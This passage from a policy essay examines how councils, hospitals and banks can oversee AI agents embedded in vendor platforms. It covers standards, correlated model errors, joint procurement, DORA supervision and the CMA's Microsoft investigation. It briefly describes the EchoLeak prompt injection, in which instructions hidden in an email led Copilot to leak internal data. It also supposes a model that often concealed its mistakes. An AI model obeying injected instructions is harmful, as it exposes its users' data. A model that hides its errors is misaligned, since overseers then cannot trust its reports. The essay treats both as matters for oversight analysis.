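FHIR was more effective than ODF at getting data out of the vendor's product, though neither did much to reduce the leading vendor's market share. The main difference was that American law required vendors to provide specified data on set terms, while the rules on ODF mostly governed which file formats public bodies used. FHIR's task was also easier, because an app that reads a patient's allergies can work at one hospital, while an office suite has to handle documents from everyone its users deal with. Replacing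 an agent on the same platform is more like adding an app at one hospital, so FHIR is the better guide to how standards would work for agents.

### The case against standardising early

An early standard may lock in a poor design. Until July 2026, many MCP servers had to keep track of each agent's session, which made large systems difficult to run. A revision that month removed the requirement. If a law had prescribed the 2025 version, vendors might have had to keep the old design or break the law to improve it.

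Companies can also use standards bodies to protect their own products. During the vote on OOXML, a Microsoft employee in Sweden offered business partners marketing support if they joined the national committee and backed the format. Microsoft called the offer a mistake, and the Swedish body annulled its vote because one company had voted more than once.

Companies that sell embedded agents also help write agent standards. SAP sits on A2A's steering committee and co-chairs a foundation working group on identity and trust, and a Microsoft engineer, McCaffrey, is a core maintainer of MCP. Both companies know what large systems need, and there is no sign that either has shaped the protocols to its advantage. But small councils rarely have staff to send, so a requirement that matters mainly to buyers, such as a full record of each tool call, may have few advocates.

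Waiting to set standards also has a drawback, because each agent built in a vendor's private format makes leaving that vendor more expensive. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, told NIST to develop standards early and revise them often, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. American health regulators found a workable way to do this by waiting until HL7 declared the core of FHIR stable, making one version compulsory, and letting vendors move to newer versions once the regulator approved them.

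Lawmakers can set rules about access sooner than rules about design. If a 2025 law had required vendors to let outside agents use the same records and tools as their own agents, at the same price, MCP's July revision would not have made that law outdated.

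## What one buyer cannot do alone

A council with full logs, its own tests and a strong contract can see only its own deployment. Suppose 300 councils use the same vendor's housing agent, each finds an average of two serious misrankings a month, and an update raises that average to three. A single council could not detect the change from one month's count, because chance would produce three or more misrankings in about a third of normal months. Twelve councils that combined their counts would expect 24 in a normal month and 36 after the update. Chance would produce 36 or more only about once in 75 normal months, so the councils would have good grounds to challenge the vendor. They would need a common definition of a serious misranking and someone to collect the numbers, but not the vendor's data.

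### One fault, many institutions

Concentration can make faults coincide even if it doesn't make them more common. If each of the 300 councils' agents failed on one day in 100, an average of three would be out of action each day, whether they came from 300 vendors or one. With 300 vendors, neighbouring councils could lend staff to those three, but with one vendor, all 300 agents could fail together three or four times a year, leaving no council with staff to lend. A large vendor may also be more reliable than a small one, which would make these shared failures rarer, but each would still affect every council.

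On 19 July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft, less than 1% of all those running Windows. The update made CrowdStrike's protection software look for a 21st input when only 20 existed, which caused Windows to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

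The CrowdStrike outage also affected hospitals. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully and colleagues (2025) scanned hospital networks from outside and found disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. CrowdStrike disputed the method, which cannot establish what caused each disruption.

Many CrowdStrike customers had chosen to stay one or two versions behind on its main software, a sensible precaution that did not help because the faulty file was a type of update that went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such files in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them. An institution is similarly exposed if it can delay a new agent but not a new model underneath it.

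#### Models that make the same mistakes

Buying from different vendors protects institutions less if the underlying models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on public tests and on screening CVs. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

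This weakens a common safeguard, in which a second model checks the first. Suppose the council's agent and its checker each misrank 10% of requests on a four-level scale. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of requests and would agree on the wrong answer for about 0.33%, or 200 of the council's 60,000 requests a year. Now suppose the checker is wrong on half of the requests the agent gets wrong, and that when both are wrong they give the same answer 60% of the time. They would then agree on the wrong answer for 3% of requests, or 1,800 a year. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves.

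#### What is known about agents

Embedded agents already have shared weaknesses. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could hide instructions in an email, and when the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, it could read them and leak internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers for every customer and said that none had been affected.

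Quality can also fall for many customers without an obvious failure. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the company's computing systems that made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem users were reporting. An institution with an agent on that model might have blamed its own instructions for the worse answers.

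It is still conjecture that a shared fault could make agents at hundreds of institutions take the same harmful action before anyone noticed. The test results make it plausible, but they come from exam questions and CVs. Working agents differ in their instructions, data and permissions, which could make their errors less alike. Because a badly ranked repair looks like any other, such a fault could be harder to detect than the CrowdStrike failure, which customers noticed as soon as their screens turned blue.

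### Buying together

Institutions that buy together can threaten to withhold far more revenue than any of them could alone. So far, institutions in the largest joint agreements have mainly used that power to lower prices.

GSA began its OneGov programme in April 2025 to negotiate for the whole US government as one customer. OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year, Anthropic matched the price, and Google offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency. An agreement with Microsoft, announced that September, gave agencies on its expensive G5 suite up to 12 months of free Copilot and discounts on other products. Agencies could join until September 2026 and keep discounted prices for up to 36 months. GSA expected savings of $3.1 billion in the first year.

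GSA's announcement of the Microsoft deal covers prices, security approvals and help with installation. It lists no right to test agents, delay a model change or receive detailed logs. GSA secured such rights later, in its October 2026 contract clause. An agency that accepted Microsoft's offer in its last weeks could therefore have discounted prices until 2029 without those rights.

The free year may also cost agencies later. A year of Copilot for 10,000 G5 users is worth $3.6 million at the commercial list price. When the free year ends, the agency must start paying or take the assistant away from staff who have built their work around it. Agencies have faced this choice before. ProPublica reported in November 2024 that Microsoft had given federal agencies free upgrades to its G5 security products after the White House asked for help in 2021. Former employees said the company expected agencies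 to keep the products and pay once the free period ended, because removing them would be expensive and disruptive, and many agencies did keep them and pay. Microsoft said it had only aimed to meet an urgent security need.

OneGov let agencies try several assistants for almost nothing, which could improve their outside options. But a separate chatbot is a poor substitute for an agent that works inside the agency's mail and files.

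The UK has a similar arrangement. The Crown Commercial Service, then the government's central buyer, signed a five-year memorandum with Microsoft that began in November 2024. It covers Microsoft 365, Copilot and the Azure cloud, and officials have put spending under it at about £9 billion. Public bodies get common discounts, whose details are not public, but each signs its own contract through a reseller. The published summary covers prices and support but not the buyer's power to inspect or delay anything. The memorandum runs until 2029, so the government has limited room to bargain for such powers before then.

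The Netherlands used its joint buying power to get privacy protections from Microsoft. In 2018 its justice ministry, which negotiates with Microsoft for the central government, commissioned a study of the data that Office sent back to Microsoft from about 300,000 government computers. The study found eight high risks to privacy. Microsoft then gave administrators new controls over this data collection, agreed to limit its use of the data, and accepted audits of its compliance. In November 2019 it extended much of the new contract wording to business customers worldwide.

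SURF, which buys technology for Dutch universities, applied the same method to Copilot. In December 2024 it found four high risks and advised members not to use the assistant. After further talks with Microsoft, it reported in September 2025 that two medium risks remained, and advised caution. These studies show that a joint buyer can get a large vendor to change its product and its terms if the buyer brings evidence and is prepared to recommend against buying. The studies were about privacy, so they would not show whether an agent ranks tenants fairly.

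Shared testing would also save money. A full round of tests on the council's 40 agents costs £60,000. If two-thirds of the cases suited every council and 12 councils split the cost of those, each would pay about £23,300, including £20,000 for its own tests of local instructions and permissions.

### Supervising the vendor directly

Banks have a form of joint oversight that does not require them to buy together. Besides prescribing contract terms, DORA lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities directly oversee technology vendors if a failure could disrupt the financial system. On 18 November 2025 they designated 19 companies. The list includes Microsoft, Oracle, SAP, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and IBM, so it covers several of the largest platform vendors. It does not include Salesforce, Workday, ServiceNow or any company that only makes AI models.

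One of the authorities leads the oversight of each vendor. It can demand documents, interview staff and inspect premises. It examines how the vendor tests its systems, handles incidents and lets customers move their data and applications elsewhere, which few banks could investigate alone. If the vendor refuses to cooperate, the authority can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover each day for up to six months.

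The authority's findings have less force because it can only issue recommendations, and the vendor has 60 days to either agree to follow them or explain why it won't. If it refuses, national supervisors can ultimately order banks to suspend or stop using the service. An order to give up Microsoft's office suite would hurt the banks at least as much as Microsoft, so the threat is hard to believe except in an emergency.

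Little about the first year of oversight is public. DORA does not require the three authorities to publish ordinary recommendations, so a bank may benefit from an inspection without learning the findings. In January 2026 the authorities agreed to share information with their British counterparts, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority.

The UK's critical third parties regime took effect on 1 January 2025 and gives regulators stronger powers over a vendor once the Treasury has designated it.

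| | EU, under DORA | UK critical third parties regime |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates vendors | The three EU financial authorities | The Treasury, usually on the regulators' advice |
| Designations | 19 in November 2025 | None in the first year |
| Main instrument | Recommendations | Binding rules and directions |
| Last resort | Supervisors order banks to stop using the service | Regulators bar the vendor from supplying it |
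| What customers receive | Depends mainly on their contracts | Incident notices and a summary of the vendor's annual self-assessment |

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the lack of designations and urged the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud companies by the end of the year. Until the Treasury designates a vendor, the stronger British powers do not benefit that vendor's customers.

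Both regimes were designed for outages and cyberattacks. A supervisor could ask how Microsoft tests a new model before switching banks to it, since such testing is part of managing change. It is less clear that either regime would cover an agent that stays online but gives worse answers. Hospitals and councils get no such supervision, though they may benefit when a vendor improves a service that banks also use.

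### The CMA's Microsoft case

Competition law covers buyers in every sector. On 31 March 2026, the UK's CMA announced that it would investigate Microsoft's business software. Microsoft and Amazon had offered changes to cloud data fees and interoperability, and the CMA's board planned to review progress after six months. In October, the regulator concluded that the companies could do more, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). It has since asked developers about cloud login systems and Kubernetes, a tool for running applications across many machines.

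The main investigation opened on 14 May. It covers Microsoft's office suite, PC and server operating systems, databases and security software, along with the Copilot features in applications such as Word and Outlook. To designate a company, the CMA must look at least five years ahead and find that the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. This finding does not imply wrongdoing.

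The CMA collected comments until 4 June and gathered evidence over the summer. It also hired Jigsaw Research to ask Microsoft's customers how they choose software, what alternatives they have and whether they could switch, according to its *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026). On 16 October it proposed the designation and published a roadmap of possible action. Comments closed on 13 November, and the CMA published the responses on 2 December. It has until 13 February 2027 to decide.

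A designation would change nothing by itself, but it would allow the CMA to impose conduct requirements, which are rules for how Microsoft behaves, after consulting on each one. The CMA could act to prevent future harm without proving past harm. It could also open a further investigation into a specific competition problem and order a remedy. If Microsoft offered changes that worked faster, the CMA could prioritise those instead. The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, which campaigns against restrictive licence terms, argues that Microsoft's conduct means the CMA cannot rely on voluntary promises.

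*Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets* reports that the CMA designated Google's search service in October 2025 and imposed three conduct requirements on it in June 2026. At the same pace, the CMA would impose its first requirements on Microsoft around October 2027.

#### Objections to the designation

Microsoft (2026) denies that its products form one ecosystem. It says that the five categories serve different purposes and face different competitors, and that many organisations use a different supplier for each. The CMA's preliminary view was that organisations combine the products to run a workplace, and that Microsoft markets them that way. The question matters for agents because Microsoft's newest bundles cross the categories. Channel Dive notes that the case coincided with the launch of the E7 suite and Agent 365, and followed cuts to Microsoft's volume discounts.

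Microsoft also told the CMA that outside AI companies can use "the same extensibility points and APIs that Microsoft itself uses", and pointed to its support for MCP and A2A. Twelve days later, it dropped the general requirement for a Copilot licence to use Work IQ. The change supports Microsoft's claim that it is becoming more open, but also suggests that open protocols had not been enough.

In its later response to the proposed decision, Microsoft argued that the scope was too broad and that commercial success does not prove entrenched power. Google and the Open Cloud Coalition, to which it belongs, supported the designation, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). The coalition cited an estimate by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that Microsoft's licensing practices cost the UK public sector about £60 million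 a year, roughly 3% of its spending on Microsoft licences. Google would profit from many of the remedies it supports, so its arguments deserve the same caution as Microsoft's.

ITIF objects that the CMA is regulating a company instead of a particular market where competition has failed, and so may ban harmless practices. It points out that the EU's Digital Markets Act, which it considers a blunter law, covers Microsoft's Windows but not its office software or AI. It warns that going further than the EU would drive investment away from the UK.

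The CMA wants to address licence terms that make Microsoft's software more expensive on rival clouds. ITIF objects that this falls outside a case about business software. But the terms are part of how Microsoft sells the software under investigation, so the CMA could regulate them without designating Microsoft's cloud business. The objection is stronger against remedies that would regulate the cloud service itself.

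The general complaint about breadth is a fair warning, because a rule that suits Word may not suit a database, and the CMA will have to justify each requirement separately. But breadth also helps a buyer whose agent draws on the office suite, the login system and the security tools, because a remedy for only one of them could leave Microsoft free to use another to the same effect.

#### Which remedies would help oversight

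The CMA wants to promote competition, which is a different goal from giving institutions more control over their agents. The table sorts the areas the CMA named in May by what each could do for rivals and for a buyer.

| Area | Possible requirement | What rivals would gain | What a buyer's oversight would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud licensing | Fair and equal prices for Microsoft software on any cloud | Amazon and Google could bid on equal terms | Very little |
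| Interoperability | Equal access to interfaces and data flows | Their agents could work properly inside Microsoft's suite | The power to replace one agent, and perhaps to use an outside monitoring tool |
| Bundling | A real choice between suites with and without an added product | A chance to compete for the money saved | A saving when the buyer turns an agent off |
| Defaults | Neutral set-up screens and prompts | More visibility | A decision before an agent starts, if the rule requires opt-in |

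Interoperability rules would help most, provided they let customers decide where their telemetry goes. The CMA noted that Microsoft may control telemetry from its products in ways that let its own services work together better than competitors' can. A rule that gave this telemetry only to rival sellers would help them build better agents, but if customers could send it to any tool they chose, the council could have an independent company monitor the housing agent.

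A separate price for Copilot would be the next most useful remedy. The council could then drop Copilot and spend the saving on another agent or on staff, and Microsoft would lose revenue when it ignored complaints. The Teams commitments show that a regulator can set such a price gap.

Rules on defaults could help a lot if they required Microsoft to leave new agents off until an administrator approved them, because the council could then test each one first. They could do almost nothing if Microsoft only had to display a rival's assistant beside its own, since staff would then be choosing between two untested agents.

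The CMA will focus particularly on Copilot. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, reports that before acting, the CMA plans to examine whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools and whether other AI companies can compete with Copilot on equal terms. Neither question covers what a customer can see of the agent it ends up with. None of the areas named in May includes free logs for customers or notice of model changes, the two things the council lacks most often.

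The law might allow the CMA to require that customers get both records of what an agent does and warning of changes to it. Conduct requirements can serve any of three aims, one of which is "trust and transparency", and the CMA could argue that business customers cannot make an informed choice about an agent without these records and warnings. It would have to show that such a requirement was effective and proportionate, and hospitals and councils would be better placed than Microsoft's rivals to supply the evidence.

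Salvador points out that the proposal does not alter existing contracts. A council that signs a three-year renewal before the CMA acts should ask for the right to move to any suite or price that the regulator later requires. The Teams commitments allowed a similar switch in Europe.

### Assessors inside the AI laboratories

Regulators and buyers deal mostly with the platform vendor, but some faults begin in the model. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. It compared the METR staff to the examiners that bank supervisors place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

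OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors can learn things that no platform customer could, such as how a company trains a model and what it does when its own staff find a problem. If METR found that a model often concealed its mistakes, every institution with an agent on that model would have reason to check the agent's logs more closely. One investigation could help thousands of buyers, including those with no testers of their own.

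A favourable report is harder to use because it covers a model, or the company that makes it, at a particular time. The council's agent combines a model with Microsoft's instructions, the council's data and a set of tools, and a well-behaved model can still rank repairs badly if the agent never looks up the tenant's age. Before relying on a report, the council would have to check which version the assessors examined, whether its agent runs on that version, and whether the platform vendor has modified it. Microsoft's standard log names the model, which provides part of this information. If a vendor switches models between requests, the council might need several reports.

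The comparison with bank examiners also has limits. Examiners get their access from the law, and their agency can penalise a bank that ignores them. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI depend on agreements with the companies they assess, and their main sanction is publicity. In Burnat and Davidson's model, an independent audit reduces harm only when its findings can lead to a penalty. A buyer could create such a penalty with a contract that lets it suspend the agent and stop paying for it after a serious published finding about the model.

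Platform vendors could extend the idea to the layer that buyers depend on most. An assessor inside Microsoft or Epic could compare an agent's errors across customers, see which updates caused them, and check whether the vendor told the affected institutions. The assessor's access to patients' and tenants' records would need strict limits, though much of the work could use error counts instead. The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI do not provide this, because neither company can see everything that a platform vendor's agent does inside a hospital or a council.
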